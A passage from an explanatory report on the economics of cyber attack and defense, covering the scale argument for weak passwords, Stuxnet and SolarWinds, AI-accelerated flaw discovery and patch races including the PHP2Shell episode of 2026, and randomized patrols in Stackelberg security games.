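where s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that person i falls victim, G<sub>i</sub> is what the attacker gains from that person, and C(N) is the cost of the whole attack.

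Suppose 1 percent of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of customers and the bank username for 1 percent. An attacker then gets into one account per million people. The attack is so simple that others will try it, and it will work on the same accounts for all of them. If the account holds $100 and 100 attackers share it, each earns an average of $1 for targeting a million people.

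The example treats the three conditions as independent, which understates the risk to the bank's customers. People who use their dog's name as a password probably also post about the dog. But even if the program could find the name for 10 percent of them, each attacker would still earn only $10.

Careless people therefore escape because careful people make the whole attack unprofitable. The number of people who share a weakness also matters more than how weak each password is. A million people are fairly safe if they each have a different bad habit, but not if they all choose "abcdefg". In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley accepted that protecting against every possible attack makes sense for high-assurance systems, but called it entirely inappropriate for crime aimed at two billion internet users.

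Florêncio and Herley built their model to explain why so little harm occurs, and did not measure what attacks cost. Part of the reason may be that banks catch fraud, which the model's formula includes as s. Stolen account details sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar, and Florêncio and Herley took this low price as a sign that turning them into cash was hard.

### When the attacker wants one victim

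Other patients' good passwords don't protect the minister whose file is at the clinic from an attacker who wants only that file. The attacker picks the method with the highest chance of success for its cost, which by definition targets the minister's weakest point. Florêncio and Herley wrote that someone facing such an attacker "can indeed afford to neglect no defense." They excluded from their analysis attackers with motives other than money, and persistent, well-resourced intruders of the kind that states employ.

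Most people escape individual attention from attackers because it is expensive. A spammer might reach 350 million people for $100, but couldn't reach 3.5 million for $1, and studying one person costs far more than sending one message. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and whose wealth is visible from outside.

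AI is making it cheaper to study each potential victim individually. Florêncio and Herley considered a criminal with 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords. If 1 percent of the owners use the same password at their bank, and a program can work out the bank username for 1 percent, the criminal has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to log in to one bank account. Florêncio and Herley thought it clearly impractical to read all 1,000 Facebook accounts for clues. But Pesoli and colleagues list a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million tokens of input, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. At that price, reading 15,000 words from each of the 1,000 accounts costs about $20. If this raised the share of usernames found to 10 percent, the criminal could expect to log in to one bank account. The criminal would still have to get past the bank's fraud checks, but the victims' obscurity would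 protect them much less.

### What the goal is worth

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, assessed the balance by comparing the value of an operation to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value to the defender of preventing it, minus the cost of doing so. The balance then depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose, so she considered sweeping claims about cyberspace as a whole misguided.

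Her main case was Stuxnet, which she attributes to the United States and Israel. In a reply to a reviewer, she put the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's defensive costs in the tens of millions. Both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. Defense therefore cost perhaps a tenth as much as attack, but the stakes were so high that neither side had much reason to worry about the cost.

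The attackers spent most of their money on skilled people and intelligence. According to *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton's Belfer Center summary of her argument, engineers pass on much of what they know about running industrial machinery without writing it down. An attacker who wants to damage the machinery therefore needs spies on the ground as well as programmers.

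Slayton judged Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it delayed Iran by less than three months. But she valued a year's delay at $10 billion, which makes three months worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the operation cost. She stressed that the estimates are good only to within a factor of ten, but they show how an attack can cost far more than the defense and still be worth making.

She attributed most of the attacker's apparent advantage to simple goals and badly managed defenses. Copying the clinic's records is simpler than making its X-ray machine malfunction without anyone noticing. Defenders have full access to their own computers and can test software before they use it, scan for flaws and install updates. Organizations that do these routine tasks well can shift costs to the attacker, but Equifax did them poorly and had 300 expired certificates.

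Brandon Valeriano, the reviewer, objected in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017) that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton answered that people study Chernobyl without thinking it typical. They also disagreed about whether anyone could estimate an operation's chance of success. Valeriano suggested using data from war games. Slayton had already asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, and learned that nobody counted them. The organizer also thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data.

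When the attacker is an AI system, researchers can now count its attempts and price them. The median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, excluding the cost of developing the model.

### One attack, thousands of victims

Jason Healey of Columbia University thinks studying one attacker and one defender misses the source of the attacker's advantage. In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021), he compared drawing conclusions from Stuxnet to studying the car industry through Rolls-Royce. Most attacks are cheaper than Stuxnet, and the worst reach many victims at once. Russian intruders directly affected 18,000 companies by breaking into one, the software company SolarWinds.

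If the SolarWinds operation had cost $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the intruders would have spent about $560 per affected company. No company could make itself too expensive to attack at that price. But Healey also points out that the intruders actively broke into only about 110 organizations, which would raise the cost to about $91,000 each. Intruders could now reach a victim very cheaply, but they still had to work to use the access.

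Healey and the two Microsoft researchers both reason from scale, but they reach opposite conclusions because they look at different weaknesses. Unlike dogs' names, which vary from owner to owner, the programs on people's computers are mostly the same few. An attacker with a flaw in one of those programs has a high chance of success against a large share of the population, and the cost barely rises with each new victim. Both papers draw on the same 2003 report about the dangers of so many computers running Microsoft's software. Healey cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once 43 percent of machines shared an exploitable flaw. For an attacker who will take any victim, a single flaw in a very common program is close to the "one" that the slogan says an attacker needs.

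Healey proposes making defense work at the same scale as attack. His model is automatic Windows updates, because one company's effort protects an enormous number of machines.

By 2025 Healey was more hopeful. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), he and Jain collected measurements from security companies and found that many had improved. The share of scanned applications with none of ten common types of serious flaw rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025. But the harm had not fallen. Median losses per incident were about 15 times higher than in 2008. The largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely to suffer one.

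One would expect that split if attackers prefer targets that cost less to attack. Large companies have made themselves more expensive to attack, and criminals can turn to clinics instead. But the figures count reported incidents, and small businesses do far more of their work online than in 2008, so attackers moving from large companies to small businesses may explain only part of the split.

### What AI changes

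For *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University reviewed research on the offense-defense balance and collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the slogan as "Attackers Only Need One Success", and the second includes "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Lohn then considered how AI might affect each argument, along with 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict. He identified 44 likely effects but no overall winner, because AI strengthens some arguments, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged.

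He also doubted that there is a single balance to measure. The term can refer to money, damage, political leverage or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Even the money is hard to measure, because published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million.

Lohn lists the time attacks take as an advantage for defenders, but in 2026 tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took little more than five hours. He also lists the fact that defenders outnumber attackers, which matters less when one attacker can run many copies of a model. His list of attackers' advantages includes defenders' need for reliable systems and their greater bureaucracy, and better models do little about either. A hospital, for example, still has to check that an automatic repair won't shut down its equipment.

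Lennart Maschmeyer takes a firmer position in *Deception and Detection* (2026), arguing that automation helps defenders more than attackers because AI models are good at the pattern recognition defenders depend on and bad at the creative deception attackers need. Irregular's tests give him some support, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. But attackers can also gain without creativity by trying more often and against more targets, as the NCSC saw in autumn 2026.

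### How much a defender should spend

*The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), assumes that an organization should minimize the sum of what it spends on security and what it expects to lose to attacks, rather than try to stop them all.

Suppose a clinic expects to lose $100,000 a year with no protection, and each measure it buys halves the expected loss. Training costs $10,000, monitoring $20,000 and a third measure $30,000.

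| Measures bought | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Training | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Training and monitoring | $30,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 |
| All three | $60,000 | $12,500 | $72,500 |

Counting only its own losses, the clinic should stop after two measures and accept occasional break-ins. If a break-in costs the patients twice as much as it costs the clinic, the combined cost to the clinic and its patients is $105,000 with two measures and $97,500 with three, so the third is worth buying. But the clinic has no financial reason to buy it unless somebody makes it pay for the patients' losses.

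Libicki and colleagues interviewed 18 heads of information security, who generally felt that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. Most had no way of knowing whether they were spending enough, because an organization can add up what it spends on security but can only guess at the attacks that spending prevented. The researchers agreed with Gaynor that criminals weigh effort against reward, and noted that a hacker usually gains much less than the victim loses. An organization facing a determined foreign intelligence service is an exception, they wrote, because its systems have to be close to impenetrable.

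The researchers then modeled how organizations of different sizes would choose, from 2015 to 2025, among training, security tools, rules for employees' own devices and disconnecting computers from the internet. The model was meant to illustrate how these choices interact, and its dollar figures depend on its assumptions. Larger organizations bought many more tools. Even weak countermeasures by attackers affected losses. If phones and other smart devices became more vulnerable, organizations could offset the damage by choosing different protections, but no combination of protections could make up for the added losses when ordinary software became more vulnerable. A clinic, for example, can buy training and monitoring, but it depends on the company that wrote its booking program to repair the flaws.

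## The race between the fix and the exploit

When the company behind the clinic's booking program discovers the flaw in how the program handles long names, the clinic is not yet any safer. The company has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it, and then the clinic has to install it. Until then, anyone else who knows about the flaw can exploit it.

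Discovery can far outpace the later steps. Anthropic announced more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws with AI. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, could trace only 126 of them to published entries in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. The gap overstates the unfinished work, because some findings may be false and developers sometimes put several flaws under one entry, as Mozilla did.

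### What a patch gives away

Releasing a patch can help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. An attacker can compare the old version of the booking program with the new one. If the new version adds a check that a name has at most 64 characters, the old one evidently lacked it, and the attacker can study a few changed lines instead of the whole program.

An exploit can appear very soon after a flaw is disclosed. The Hacker News reported that before a release in May 2026, the developers of Drupal, a program for running websites, told users to set time aside because exploits might follow "within hours or days". When the makers of cPanel, which web-hosting companies use to manage servers, disclosed a serious flaw on April 28, 2026, a researcher published a working exploit the same day, according to *Reverse-Engineering CVE-2026-41940 (SessionScribe)* (MacDonald, 2026). *Dynamic Attack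 Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to attack newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents broke into a real system in under four hours, and the campaign reached at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, writes the length of the dangerous period as

max(0, T − δ/m),

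where T is the time from discovery to repair, δ is the time an attacker would once have needed to build a reliable exploit, and m is how many times faster AI makes that work. If repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 40, the clinic is never in danger. If AI makes exploit-building four times faster, the exploit is ready on day 10, and the clinic is in danger for 20 days without having become any slower.

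### What the exploitation records show

Garrity's company, VulnCheck, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and added 495 to it in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had started exploiting 23 percent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025, so even a clinic that installed every patch immediately could have been too late.

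Garrity also collected 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, roughly the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. He concluded that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest" and that the evidence did not support the alarm.

The 14 are a minimum, since the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. According to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026), a hosting company saw attempts to use the cPanel flaw about 64 days before its disclosure. Any count made in those two months would not have included the flaw among those exploited. One organization's list may also omit flaws that another has seen attacked. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against vulnerable machines it had set up to observe attacks, and CISA's official catalog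 included only 12 of those 61.

Many of the AI-found flaws were also so new that attackers had little time to exploit them. A low exploitation rate may mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had enough older flaws to work with.

The fall in the median is hard to interpret too. VulnCheck calculated it only for flaws that attackers exploited, so the clinic can't use it to estimate how likely a given flaw is to be exploited within 80 days. The median could also fall without any attacker getting faster. The number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45 percent from one half-year to the next, and when a larger share of flaws are new, a larger share of the flaws that attackers pick will be new.

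Attackers used about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025. This is better evidence that early attacks had not surged by mid-2026. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, saw a sharper change a year earlier, when newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. These counts matter more to defenders than the percentage exploited. If the number of published flaws doubles and attackers still use 200, the percentage halves, but defenders have just as many urgent patches to install and must identify them among twice as many flaws.

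### The PHP emergency of October 2026

VulnCheck's figures end before the year's biggest patching emergency, which involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The emergency began with several worrying bugs that researchers found in 2024 but nobody fixed because they didn't seem exploitable, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew of one of them.

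In 2026, a research group called Calif used AI to help build working exploits for two flaws in PHP, which became known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a server without logging in, even if the website's own code had no mistakes. The Hacker News credits Calif, the security company Wiz and OpenAI with finding and reporting them. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in one of the flaws, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data, which PHP would later treat as valid.

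The repair took months, and EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's explanation that a shortage of specialists and decision-making by consensus delayed work on one flaw. The plan was to give the fixes to the largest web hosts first and disclose the flaws on October 22.

On October 20, details of the flaws leaked, including their catalog numbers. PHP's developers released the fixes the next day. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) notes that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages that people could install.

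Some administrators took their websites offline until they could update them, according to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Others looked for a setting that would block the attack. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collects some suggestions, such as refusing file uploads, along with a reply from Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's developers, that only updating would work.

The mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow at first, but there were real attacks:

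- Amazon reported that someone had exploited the flaws before their disclosure. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.
- By October 28, attackers linked to China had taken over 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. The targets were in four countries.
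- On November 19, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. One existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports.

Whittaker attributes the limited damage to the early patching of large hosts and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. He considers the secrecy largely successful, while TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo. The secret held for months but leaked two days before the planned disclosure, so both descriptions fit. The months of secrecy helped customers of the large hosts more than people running PHP on neglected servers.

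In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle the question, because many of the most likely victims had patched their servers or taken them offline.

### When discovery outpaces repair

PHP's developers struggled with a handful of flaws, and with AI tools a small team may receive hundreds. Suppose the company behind the booking program confirms 10 flaws a week and can fix 12. If a new tool raises the number confirmed to 30, the backlog grows by 18 a week. After ten weeks, 180 flaws are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 weeks unless someone gives it priority.

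Deciding which flaws to move up also gets harder. In Faghani's model, the quality of that sorting is

1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

once L, the ratio of incoming flaws to the number the staff can assess, exceeds 1. The constant γ measures how badly overload affects them. If γ is 1 and twice as many flaws arrive as the staff can assess, quality falls by half and the danger from each waiting flaw doubles, because urgent fixes get stuck behind trivial ones.

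A flood of discoveries ends once people have found the old flaws, because in the long run they can't find flaws faster than programmers create them. How long the backlog lasts depends on how many more flaws a team can fix each week than programmers add. If a tool finds 1,000 old flaws at once and programmers add 10 new ones a week, a team that fixes 12 a week needs 500 weeks to catch up, while a team that fixes 24 needs about 71.

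Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems in which AI made discovery up to ten times faster. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs and discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity gave a final risk score of 0.66. Separating systems so that a break-in was 60 percent harder to spread gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. The paper's abstract says that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks of this kind, but in these results faster repair left less risk. Faghani chose pessimistic inputs rather than measuring them. Even with both defenses, attackers controlled a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within the first three of 70 time steps.

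The model also counts only flaws that the defender has found and not yet fixed. It assumes that a flaw does no harm until the defender finds it, so finding one can only increase the danger until someone fixes it. This assumption is reasonable if attackers learn of each flaw when the defender does, through a leak or because they use the same tools. But if attackers already know about the flaw, as some apparently did with PHP2Shell, the danger began long before the defender found it.

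Cosandal and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring time from when a programmer creates the flaw. The defender takes time to find the flaw, which then joins a queue for repair. If γ flaws join the queue each month and the team can fix μ, each flaw spends an average of 1/(μ − γ) months there, including the repair itself. (This γ is unrelated to Faghani's.) With 10 arrivals a month, the average is half a month if the team can fix 12 and two months if it can fix 10.5, so a nearly full workload is dangerous even when the team is keeping up.

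Attackers who use a flaw attract others. If each draws in new attackers at rate λ and leaves at rate θ, their number grows at rate λ − θ. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and μ − γ. An infinite average comes from the rare flaws that stay open for a very long time, and it requires an unlimited supply of attackers. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest, and the average is always finite.

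In the first version, the defender may fall behind even if AI helps both sides equally. Suppose λ is 3 a month, θ is 2 and the defender's discovery rate is 1.5. Attackers then grow at a rate of 1, so the defender discovers flaws fast enough. If AI doubles both λ and the discovery rate but leaves θ at 2, attackers grow at a rate of 4 and the defender's discovery rate is only 3.

### Why organizations patch late

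The queue in these models ends when someone applies the fix, and for many organizations that is the slowest step. Britain's NCSC argues that AI will help attackers more than it will help with this step. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes the NCSC's argument, which borrows security researcher Halvar Flake's line that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

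An attacker can find out whether an exploit works by trying it, and AI systems do well at problems with such clear feedback. The clinic's manager has to find money to replace an old server, or persuade the dentists to accept a morning without bookings, and a better AI model doesn't make those decisions any easier. Attacking is also the attacker's whole job, while security is only one of the clinic's many costs.

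The contrast is slightly overstated, because criminal groups have organizational problems too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites one group, Conti, that struggled to fill skilled jobs. AI may ease that problem by doing some of the work. But the PHP case supports the NCSC's point about defenders, since slow decisions and a lack of staff delayed a repair that was technically possible.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites British government figures showing that only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Companies tend to wait until after a successful attack to spend more on security.

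Patching late was not necessarily foolish, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, so any one company would probably escape attack. AI makes each extra attack cheaper, which changes attackers' profit calculations, and it also lets them develop exploits sooner. A company that catches up with today's best practice may therefore still patch too slowly.

### Faster fixes

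Defenders are speeding up too, as the AI-assisted fixes for Firefox and Linux show. Garrity notes that CISA now recommends installing some patches within three days, such as those for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The NCSC is planning Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

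The benefit of speeding up one step depends on how long the others take. Suppose the booking company needs 5 days to confirm a flaw, 10 to write the fix and 10 to test and release it, and the clinic installs it 30 days later, for a total of 55 days. An AI system that writes the fix in one day reduces the total to 46. If the clinic instead installs the fix 3 days after its release, the total falls to 28. The most important period, when attackers can study the patch but the clinic hasn't installed it, also falls from 30 days to 3.

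Automatic updates can do this for ordinary software, but they may install a patch that breaks something. The NCSC suggests starting with AI tools that advise a person, on a limited set of systems where mistakes are easy to undo. Mistakes are easier to undo on a booking server that can return to yesterday's version than on an X-ray machine.

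## Guarding many targets with few guards by randomizing

A patch protects the clinic's server all day, but some defenses can be in only one place at a time. Police can't search every car that enters an airport, and the clinic's manager can't read every log. The first of Howard and LeBlanc's principles is that the attacker picks the weakest spot, so a defender who can't cover everything should expect to lose at the uncovered spot if the attacker knows which one it is. Choosing what to guard at random each day still leaves something unguarded, but it forces the attacker to guess which spot that is.

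### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 6 if an attack on the first target succeeds and 4 if an attack on the second succeeds, and the attacker gains the same amount. The attacker can attack only one target, and gains nothing if the guard is there. The attacker watches for a few weeks and learns how often the guard stands at each target, but can't tell where the guard will be tomorrow.

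If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker goes to the second and gains 4. If the guard spends a share p of the time at the first target, the attacker gains an average of 6(1 − p) by attacking there and 4p by attacking the second.

| Time at the first target | Expected gain at the first | Expected gain at the second | What the defender concedes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
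| 80% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The two gains both equal 2.4 when p is 0.6. Guarding the first target more than that raises the attacker's gain from the second, and guarding it less raises the gain from the first, so one guard can't keep the attacker's gain below 2.4.

Randomizing cuts the expected loss by 40 percent without adding a second guard. The attacker still succeeds 40 percent of the time at the first target or 60 percent at the second, so the defense fails by the slogan's standard. But if an attack costs 3, an attacker who would gain 1 against the fixed guard would lose 0.6 on average against the random one, and so has no reason to attack when the guard is random.

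### The general method

The example is a small Stackelberg security game, as defined in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014). The defender has a list of targets and a limited number of resources, such as guards, and chooses the probability that each target will be covered. The attacker observes these probabilities and then attacks one target. Each side's payoff depends on whether the attacked target is covered, and coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

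The best probabilities are easy to find if guards can go anywhere and stop every attack they meet, and if the attacker gains what the defender loses. The defender picks a level L and covers each target just enough to bring the attacker's expected gain there down to L. A target worth v needs a coverage of 1 − L/v. The defender then lowers L until the guards run out. With m guards and k targets worth more than L, this happens at

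L = (k − m) / (1/v<sub>1</sub> + … + 1/v<sub>k</sub>).

For the two targets, L is 1 / (1/6 + 1/4), or 2.4. Adding a third target worth 3 raises L to about 2.67, and the guard should spend 56 percent of the time at the first target, 33 percent at the second and 11 percent at the third. If the third target is worth only 2, the guard should never go there, because the attacker can expect 2.4 elsewhere and so has no reason to attack it even when it is always unguarded.

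Randomizing does little when guards are very scarce. With one guard and 100 targets worth 10 each, L is 9.9, because the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding any given target unguarded.

The defender's gain from choosing the probabilities carefully, instead of treating all targets alike, depends on the values. In the two-target example, the defender concedes 3 with equal coverage, so the best coverage improves on that by 20 percent. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which presents software for solving such problems, reports an improvement of about 80 percent, but for a single game with randomly generated values.

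### Telling the attacker the odds

The defender in the two-target game has to keep only the day's choice of target secret. The defender could publish the 60 percent figure without losing anything, because the attacker can't use it to gain more than 2.4.

When the two sides want different things, committing to known odds can even help the defender. In this example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

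| | Attacker chooses c | Attacker chooses d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender chooses a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender chooses b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the defender should choose a, which gives the defender 1 more than b whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out and chooses c, so the defender gets 1. If the defender instead commits to choosing a 49 percent of the time and b 51 percent, the attacker does slightly better with d, and the defender gets 2.49 on average. Sometimes choosing b, which looks worse, helps the defender because it changes the attacker's best choice.

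A defender who commits first never does worse than one who doesn't, apart from complications over ties, because the defender can always commit to the odds they would have used anyway. But *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) stresses that this advantage depends on the attacker watching for some time before acting. Korzhyk and colleagues doubted that attackers always do, because watching takes resources and undercover officers are hard to observe.

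The defender often doesn't need to know whether an attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, the best odds to commit to are also a sound choice against an attacker who hasn't seen them. The proof requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Air marshals don't meet this condition, because they can't fly out without flying back, but in the experiments exceptions to the result were very rare when the attacker attacked only one target.

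### Airports, harbors and wildlife parks

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport. Three months later, they began using it to assign dog teams to the eight terminals. Their program, ARMOR, replaced a routine of alternating checkpoints, which an observer could have learned. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) notes that people are also bad at inventing random schedules.

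ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, from smugglers to well-financed terrorists, and picks each schedule at random, using odds it has calculated. Suppose the police have two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, and C matters least. ARMOR might choose A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent, so road C would have a checkpoint 30 percent of the time. Officers can overrule the schedule when they have specific intelligence. ARMOR warns them if they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one, because frequent changes would make the schedules depart from the calculated odds.

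In the researchers' model, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's odds protected the airport better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. But the model scored both schedules with the same values ARMOR had used to calculate its own. With equal numbers of dogs, ARMOR was bound to score higher, and if the values were wrong, its real advantage could have been much smaller. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows how many arrests the old routine would have produced.

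The US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in April 2011. It chose Boston partly for its relatively simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. A risk analysis company estimated the value of each target from the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack might cause.

PROTECT does not assume that attackers calculate perfectly. As An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, explain, it uses a "quantal response" model, in which the probability that the attacker chooses a target is proportional to

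e<sup>λ × expected gain</sup>.

If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and if λ is very large, the attacker always chooses the best target. PROTECT sets λ at 1.5. In the two-target example, if the guard divides the time equally, the attacker's expected gains are 3 and 2. With λ at 1.5, the attacker would choose the first target 82 percent of the time. In simulations where crews didn't carry out patrols exactly as planned, PROTECT's schedules did better than those designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

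The Coast Guard also compared real patrols before and after the change. Before it, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and crews visited the more valuable areas often on some days and rarely on others. Afterward, the weekly drop disappeared and crews visited the valuable areas more evenly. A team of mock attackers judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent, and crews reported some illicit activity, whereas earlier records had shown none. But the mock attackers had also taught the crews how to patrol better, so these improvements can't all be credited to the schedules. The Coast Guard also couldn't count the attacks that its patrols deterred.

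People who use random schedules also need randomness explained to them. One user suspected a fault because PROTECT had scheduled no patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, chance alone would leave about two of those hours unused.

Poachers are easier to study than terrorists because they leave many more traces. A program called PAWS predicts where they will set snares and uses the predictions to plan ranger patrols. Xu, Gholami and colleagues tested the predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019). They sent rangers to areas with high, medium and low predicted risk without telling them which was which. In the first Cambodian trial, rangers found signs of poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36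 low-risk squares, after covering broadly similar distances in each group.

The first Ugandan trial is less convincing. Rangers found poaching in 6 of 18 high-risk squares and 2 of 10 low-risk ones, but they patrolled almost six times as far in the high-risk squares. Per kilometer, they found about twice as many poaching sites in the low-risk squares. In the second Ugandan trial, rangers found more poaching in the high-risk squares by either measure. A newer project, *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025), plans to keep patrol effort similar across the groups and count snares per kilometer, which would avoid the problem.

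The trials show that PAWS can often identify the targets poachers prefer, which a defender needs to know to decide how often to guard each one. They did not compare random patrols with predictable ones or measure whether poaching fell. Rangers at Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300, but they were also searching places that earlier patrols had neglected. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports a successful test of the game-theoretic part of PAWS in Malaysia, where patrols found multiple signs of people and animals. Such signs help rangers find poachers but don't show that randomizing patrols deterred them.

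### An experiment with drunk drivers

The strongest evidence about randomizing comes from the Indian state of Rajasthan, although nobody there used a security game to set the odds. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned police stations to one of three policies. Some stations held checkpoints for drunk drivers only on the best road for catching them, on the same day each week where possible. Others moved them unpredictably among the three best roads, and the rest held no extra checkpoints. The larger of two rounds, in 2011, covered 183 stations.

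Accidents at night fell by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent around the stations with moving checkpoints, though the figure for deaths is much less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary based on an earlier version of the analysis, reports smaller reductions of 29 and 30 percent, but also shows an advantage for moving checkpoints.

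Drivers learned to avoid the police. The more often a station held checkpoints on its one fixed road, the fewer drunk drivers it caught per night. This did not happen where the checkpoints moved. But drivers did not simply switch roads. After the campaign, the police held one checkpoint on each area's second-best road. Even in areas where all the earlier checkpoints had been on the best road, the police caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met the police on one road expected to meet them on others too.

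In the researchers' model, concentrating most checkpoints on one road was sometimes better than spreading them out. Given what Rajasthan's drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had known from the start how long and intense the campaign would be, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days and put 90 percent of checkpoints on the most popular road. The police therefore need to know what drivers believe as well as which roads they prefer.

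### Audits and network inspection

Hospitals face a similar problem with their own staff, who can open patient records they have no reason to read. Investigating every access would cost too much. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model this as a security game in which the hospital also chooses a punishment, x. If the hospital audits a record with probability p, an employee who misuses it can expect

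p × (gain if audited − x) + (1 − p) × (gain if not audited).

Punishment costs the hospital something too, because people work less well in a climate of fear.

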